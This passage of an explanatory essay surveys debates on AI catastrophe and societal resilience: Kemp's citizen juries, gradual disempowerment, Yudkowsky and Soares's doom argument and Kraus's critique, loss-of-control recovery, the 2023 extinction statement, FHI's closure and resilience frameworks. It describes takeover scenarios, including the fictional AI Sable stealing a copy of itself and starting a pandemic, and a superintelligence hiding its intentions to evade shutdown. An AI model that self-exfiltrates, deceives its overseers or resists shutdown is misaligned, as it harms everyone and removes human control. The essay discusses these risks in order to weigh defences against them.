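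Kemp's main remedy is democracy, in the form of citizens' assemblies and juries. He imagines a jury of 100 randomly chosen Americans deciding in 1945 whether to test the first atomic bomb, when physicists could not rule out that it would ignite the atmosphere. He is almost certain they would have refused. In April 2026, according to Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse*, he proposed that juries briefed by experts also have a say over technologies such as AI. He would cap personal wealth at $10 million and make companies pay for the damage they cause. He also wants voters to elect leaders who will scrap nuclear weapons, technology monopolies and fossil fuels.

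Much of what Kemp proposes is prevention, so his book is not a pure case for resilience. A jury that forbids training a dangerous AI model stops a hazard at its source, as does a government that dismantles its warheads. Kemp objects to handling each hazard in isolation and to leaving the decisions to the people who profit from them.

The Irish Times found Kemp's remedies "far too vague to inspire much confidence". His account of history also points to a problem with them. Jehn notes that a less extractive empire could often afford only a smaller army, which made it easier to conquer. A country whose juries slow down AI could likewise fall behind a rival without them. Since a jury in one country cannot bind another, Kemp's plan needs international agreements as well as better democracy at home.

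### AI catastrophe without a takeover

Kemp also worked on a more technical account of how the world produces its own catastrophes, *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from hazards and vulnerabilities and adds amplification and latent risk. Amplification is the process by which a shock causes far more damage than its direct impact. In 2021, for example, one container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Latent risk is a danger that present arrangements create but that takes effect only later, for instance when survivors of a catastrophe try to rebuild.

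They think the world has become more vulnerable because it is more connected, less diverse and more reliant on technology that no individual fully understands. Connections also protect people, a trade-off they explain with a borrowed thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. Suppose each separate ladder has a 1% chance of falling in a year. On average, one falls every year, and the chance of losing all 100 is negligible. If tying them together reduces the chance of a fall to 0.1%, the average loss drops to a tenth of a ladder a year, but every year now brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them all.

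Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that AI could contribute to a catastrophe in this way well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work). Less advanced AI could destabilise economies and societies, or make biological and nuclear dangers worse.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and overt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken a society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. Kemp's four steps follow the accumulative pattern, but with inequality causing the damage instead of AI.

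*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a loss that may not need a final shock at all. They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. AI could remove that need. One chain of events might run like this:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and competitors that keep their staff lose business.
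2. Wages shrink, so governments depend less on taxes from workers and more on a few companies that own AI.
3. Governments use AI for administration, policing and defence. Strikes and mutinies lose their force, and politicians have less reason to listen to the public.
4. People forget how to run farms, hospitals and power grids without AI, so switching it off would cost many lives.
5. When most people finally want to reverse course, they cannot compel anyone to do it and have no safe way to do it themselves.

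No AI system in this chain has to rebel or deceive anyone. Backup food and power supplies would help by making it safer to switch AI off, but they would not restore the public's bargaining power. Resilience could even make matters worse because, as Arnscheidt and colleagues point out, the feedbacks that keep a good system stable can also trap people in a bad one.

The chain is still a prediction, and any of its steps might not happen. For instance, voters might tax AI companies heavily and share out the money. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of following from the ones before it, the whole chain would have only about a 33% chance of happening. Someone who fears gradual disempowerment can answer that many other chains lead to the same result, so the total risk is higher than the risk from any one of them.

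### The case that no society could withstand superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also claim to know the outcome without knowing how it will come about, but they expect a decisive catastrophe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, though they do not say when. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against Stockfish, a program stronger than any human, can predict losing without being able to predict the moves.

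Kraus's critical review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), sets out the argument for AI doom. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, have strong financial reasons to succeed, and face no known physical barrier. Engineers build such systems through training, which adjusts billions of numbers, rather than by writing them line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the system will behave. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks also makes it act as if it wanted things, much as the chess program Stockfish defends its queen.

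Those goals may differ from the ones its developers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, yet people came to crave ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals might have little use for humans. In a conflict, it could think faster than people, copy itself and invent weapons they had never imagined. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's chances to those of a cavalry regiment from 1825 against a modern army.

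If they are right, spare generators and food stores will not save anyone once a hostile superintelligence exists, and only prevention can help. They therefore want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and stop research that could lead to superintelligence. Kemp's juries might vote for such a treaty, but they would have to do so before a superintelligence is built.

Kraus thinks the argument leaves too many questions unanswered. AI companies can pause their work, run tests and make changes, but evolution had no engineer who could do this. Intelligence also does not guarantee power. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their case with a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories could make both steps harder.

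In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but its developers do no real safety testing and no country has meaningful AI regulation. Kraus called these assumptions unrealistic. Leading companies already test their models for dangerous behaviour, and the European Union has an AI law. The story was too pessimistic about precautions, but the existing ones may still be inadequate.

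The central disagreement is about how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that safety methods that work on weaker systems may fail on the first system able to kill everyone, just as tests on Earth cannot guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a sudden change. If abilities grow more gradually, people may see serious failures while they can still recover and correct the next system.

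### Whether recovery is possible

Anyone who assumes that recovery is impossible has little reason to plan for it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, finds that research on loss of control is almost entirely about prevention rather than what to do afterwards. He separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible, and argues that societies can move some cases from the second group to the first.

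Suppose a government could stop a runaway AI system only by shutting down the electricity grid. If the shutdown would also cut off food and medicine for millions, ministers might hesitate until it was too late. Food reserves, secure supplies of medicine and backup power would reduce the harm and make ministers more willing to act. Gruetzemacher adds that governments can start on these measures now, without first solving alignment or agreeing to pause AI development.

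Preparing for recovery would be valuable even with modest success. Suppose Ord's 10% risk from AI consisted entirely of takeovers from which nobody could recover. If preparation made recovery possible in one case out of ten, the risk would fall to 9%, the same reduction as preventing a tenth of the takeovers.

Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superintelligence would anticipate the shutdown and hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. Preparation cannot rule that out, so Gruetzemacher's argument is most convincing for systems that are dangerous but still limited. His point also connects the gradual and sudden accounts of catastrophe. As people come to depend more on AI, shutting it down does more damage, so they may not survive a takeover that they could have survived a decade earlier.

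### What history before AI can show

Kemp believes that history still applies because human psychology has not changed and the modern world is "simply an intensification of the past", with more energy, more cities and more hierarchy. Riggins doubts that past collapses are a guide to the future and thinks Kemp contradicts himself. Kemp's reasons for expecting a modern collapse to be worse, such as nuclear weapons and global dependence, are also reasons to be careful about comparing it with ancient ones.

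History is most useful for the parts of the problem that depend on people, such as how rulers behave in arms races and which societies cope well with shocks. It cannot show whether engineers will manage to align a superintelligence.

The nearest precedent for meeting a much stronger opponent is colonial conquest. Jehn cites estimates that up to 90% of the population died in the Americas, Australia and Hawaii. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about how badly such an encounter can go. But the conquerors also relied on disease and on stirring up divisions among their opponents, which supports Kemp's view that a society's internal weaknesses matter. The comparison is loose because the conquerors were human and often needed the labour of the people they conquered.

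Kemp's pattern may not hold in the future for a related reason. Many early Goliaths fell because they depended on people who could leave or rebel. A regime whose machines did the farming, policing and fighting would not have that weakness, so past collapses do not guarantee that it would ever fall.

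## The 2023 extinction statement, the closure of FHI and the growth of governance and resilience work

Governments were already aware of the fear that AI might end humanity when Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that read, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

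The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. In the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the Center said that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that it hoped a short text would open up discussion.

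The statement was easy to sign because it contains no probability, no account of how AI would kill people and no remedy. People who expected a superintelligence to take over and people who feared an engineered pandemic could both sign without saying whether companies should stop developing AI. A forecaster with a very low estimate could also sign, because Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, so ranking AI beside nuclear war does not commit anyone to a figure like his 1 in 10 for AI. The signatures show that many experts took the hazard seriously, but they are poor evidence of how large those experts thought the risk was.

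### From the statement to policy

In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), read the full extinction statement to the European Parliament, then proposed a global framework for AI and an international panel of experts modelled on the IPCC, which reviews climate science for governments. According to *Big bang, low bar*, existential risk from AI was also a topic in the White House and Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. World leaders at the summit asked for a regular scientific review of AI risks. Bengio chairs the review, and its second edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

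The Center for AI Safety also helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have created an oversight board, required safety tests for AI models and made large technology companies legally liable (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026). The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

It is hard to tell how much of this the statement caused. ChatGPT had come out six months earlier, and the European Union was already negotiating its AI Act. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers ChatGPT as the simpler explanation for the growth in both AI investment and worry about extinction. The statement at least gave politicians a specific hazard to name and eminent people to cite.

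### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Almost immediately, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They thought most signatories believed that runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. They argued that the company leaders who signed should have shut down their data centres at once if they really feared their current systems. They said AI was already doing harm, and that people misusing it were a more immediate danger than a machine acting on its own. They also suspected that the rules these leaders wanted would entrench the leaders' power.

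They asked instead for institutions that reduce existing harms and can deal with new risks as people learn about them, which is close to the resilience approach. Their premise about timing is weaker now that some of the most accurate AI forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but their point about power does not depend on timing.

The editors of *Nature* made a similar complaint in 2023. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) repeated it, partly on the grounds that researchers have limited resources. The usual reply is that society can work on both, as Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had said in the press release.

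Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether concern about AI catastrophe competes with concern about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about either AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was and how much it would matter.

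The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

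This is good evidence about people who read headlines, but much weaker evidence about a legislature with time for only one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question.

### Why the Future of Humanity Institute closed

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was shutting down while governments were taking up a hazard it had studied for years. Bostrom had founded it at Oxford in 2005 as a three-year project, and at its peak, just before the Covid-19 pandemic, it had about 40 staff. Its final report, Sandberg (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, records two large grants from Open Philanthropy, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Much of the second remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI,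 had little capacity for hiring and later stopped it.

According to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006, mainly blames bureaucracy for its closure. After a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, FHI staff still had to deal with 308 emails before they could spend it. He also faults FHI for putting too little effort into university politics, misjudging how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and struggling to replace its informal structure as it grew.

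The journalist Tom Ough collected harsher accounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, wrote that being uncooperative seriously and constantly harmed the institute. Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that Oxford took this badly.

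In January 2023, Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom says the university told him that it closed FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had nothing to do with the closure. Oxford has not contradicted him, though its public statement gives no specific reason.

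Several of these explanations could be true at the same time, and none concerns the quality of FHI's forecasts. The freeze began before Cremer and Kemp published their criticism and before FTX collapsed. The faculty also did not reject all research of this kind, since the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on big-picture questions in a more conventional academic style, was still open there when FHI closed.

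FHI had also worked on resilience. Its researchers wrote "Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction" and contributed to a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. The university's bureaucracy hindered forecasting too. Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", led a Covid-19 forecasting project at FHI and was offered money to expand it, but accepting the grant through the university was too difficult.

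FHI's governance team, which began in 2017 and grew into its largest group, had already left the university in 2021 and become the Centre for the Governance of AI. Ord now works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to develop safe AI, and other former staff went to AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

### Where effective altruists put their effort

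The governance team's success fits the common claim that effective altruism's AI work has moved from technical safety to governance, systemic risk and resilience. Open Philanthropy's $196 million for AI risk by December 2021 cannot be used as a baseline for measuring this shift, because it combines technical research with other work. Open Philanthropy even classed its 2017 grant to FHI as AI spending, although FHI also studied pandemics and ethics.

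Technical AI safety research has kept its main funder. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited applications for about $40 million in grants for such research. That equals a fifth of what it had given to all work on AI risk by the end of 2021.

Governance work has grown, but FHI started its governance team years before the FTX collapse. Its researchers had concluded that a technical solution would not be enough if companies and governments failed to use it. Some research on systemic risk also comes from people with a background in this community, such as Kulveit.

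The evidence for a move into resilience is weaker. Bengio and colleagues name mostly AI companies and government agencies as funders of AI resilience. Anthropic announced $10 million for research on AI's economic effects, and the UK AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in small grants for protecting societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes it covers.

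The movement's stated priorities have narrowed towards AI but now cover a wider range of its dangers. In 2025 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that Benjamin Todd co-founded, announced that it would focus on helping the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. That year William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that solving alignment would leave other dangers, such as new weapons and small groups using AI to seize power. Kemp would recognise some of these dangers. But both 80,000 Hours and MacAskill start from a forecast that AI may soon transform the world, so they still rely on prediction even though they now consider more hazards.

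### What resilience work consists of

Bengio and colleagues divide resilience measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb the damage, recover afterwards or adapt so that the next shock does less harm. The table gives some of their examples.

| | Biological or chemical attack | Cyberattack | Deceptive AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences | Find and repair software flaws | Teach people what AI can fake |
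| Absorb | Detect outbreaks early and quarantine | Isolate infected systems and run essential services on backups | Detect and label fakes as they spread |
| Recover | Use stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics | Restore data from offline copies | Notify the public and correct the record |
| Adapt | Strengthen international biosecurity rules | Report incidents so that others can learn | Make the people responsible legally liable |

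Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are not. The examples in the table draw on experience from before AI was involved, and there is little evidence of how well they work against AI-related harm.

A measure can also fail because of a weakness elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Other measures carry response risks. An AI system that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them, but criminals can use the same system to break in.

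Official interest in resilience has grown nonetheless. The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities that scientists, companies and government institutes drew up in 2025. The first edition had three parts: assessing risks, developing safe systems and controlling them after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) added societal resilience as a fourth, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough.

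The problem is clearest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers cannot recall these models after release, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Casper and colleagues therefore call for research on how society can withstand misuse. They keep the three original parts, so prevention remains.

### Measuring a country's resilience

A government that wants to become more resilient needs to know where it is weak. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to find out. An assessor first chooses a risk, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and then collects indicators of three things:

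- **Vulnerability** includes conditions such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- **Coping capacity** means the resources available just after a shock, such as cybersecurity specialists and emergency response teams.
- **Adaptive capacity** means longer-term policies, such as security standards and training for future specialists.

Governments could use the results to guide public spending, and an AI company could learn from them that a model with some hacking ability needs stronger safeguards in a country with poor cyber defences. A follow-up, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), extends the framework to companies and AI agents.

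Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia using public data. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, in screening purchases of chemical and biological materials, and in the government's cybersecurity. They did not give the country a score. Without an agreed ideal or comparable figures for other countries, nobody could say whether Australia was resilient enough.

They also left out loss of control over AI, including the takeover that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares, because researchers have not yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to cope with it. The framework does cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical attacks.

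### How much resilience depends on prediction

Many resilience measures work only against a threat that somebody has already identified. In DNA synthesis screening, a company that makes DNA to order checks each requested sequence for signs of danger and may also check the customer. Somebody first has to predict that attackers will order DNA and work out which sequences they might want. Offline backups are more general because they help after a cyberattack, a software failure or a fire, but they don't protect people from a virus.

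Choosing between specific and general measures also requires prediction. Suppose DNA screening would halve the expected harm from engineered pandemics and have no other effect, while better emergency services would, for the same money, reduce the expected harm from every hazard by a tenth. Screening would prevent more harm if engineered pandemics account for more than a fifth of all expected harm, since half of a fifth is a tenth. A government choosing between the two therefore needs at least a rough estimate of that share.

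Advocates of resilience accept this. Bengio and colleagues write that it is difficult to design targeted measures without knowing which risks are most likely or most serious, and their report uses forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. Gandhi and colleagues likewise want evidence of likelihood and severity to decide which risks their framework should cover. But some decisions need less precise estimates than others. In the example, a government would make the same choice whether it put *s* at 30%, 80% or anywhere in between.

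In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They also urge institutional reform.

Much less money is spent on resilience than on AI. Bengio and colleagues compare known resilience funding with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. That comparison does not show that resilience is more neglected than other defences, such as alignment research or model testing. Resilience could also become less neglected if the OpenAI Foundation spends a large part of its $25 billion on it.

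Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view that people and organisations will set the pace is itself a forecast. If organisations adopt AI slowly, governments will have time to reform institutions before the largest effects arrive. If a superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027 and its effects spread quickly, many of those reforms would come too late, and governments would have to rely on measures they could introduce within months.
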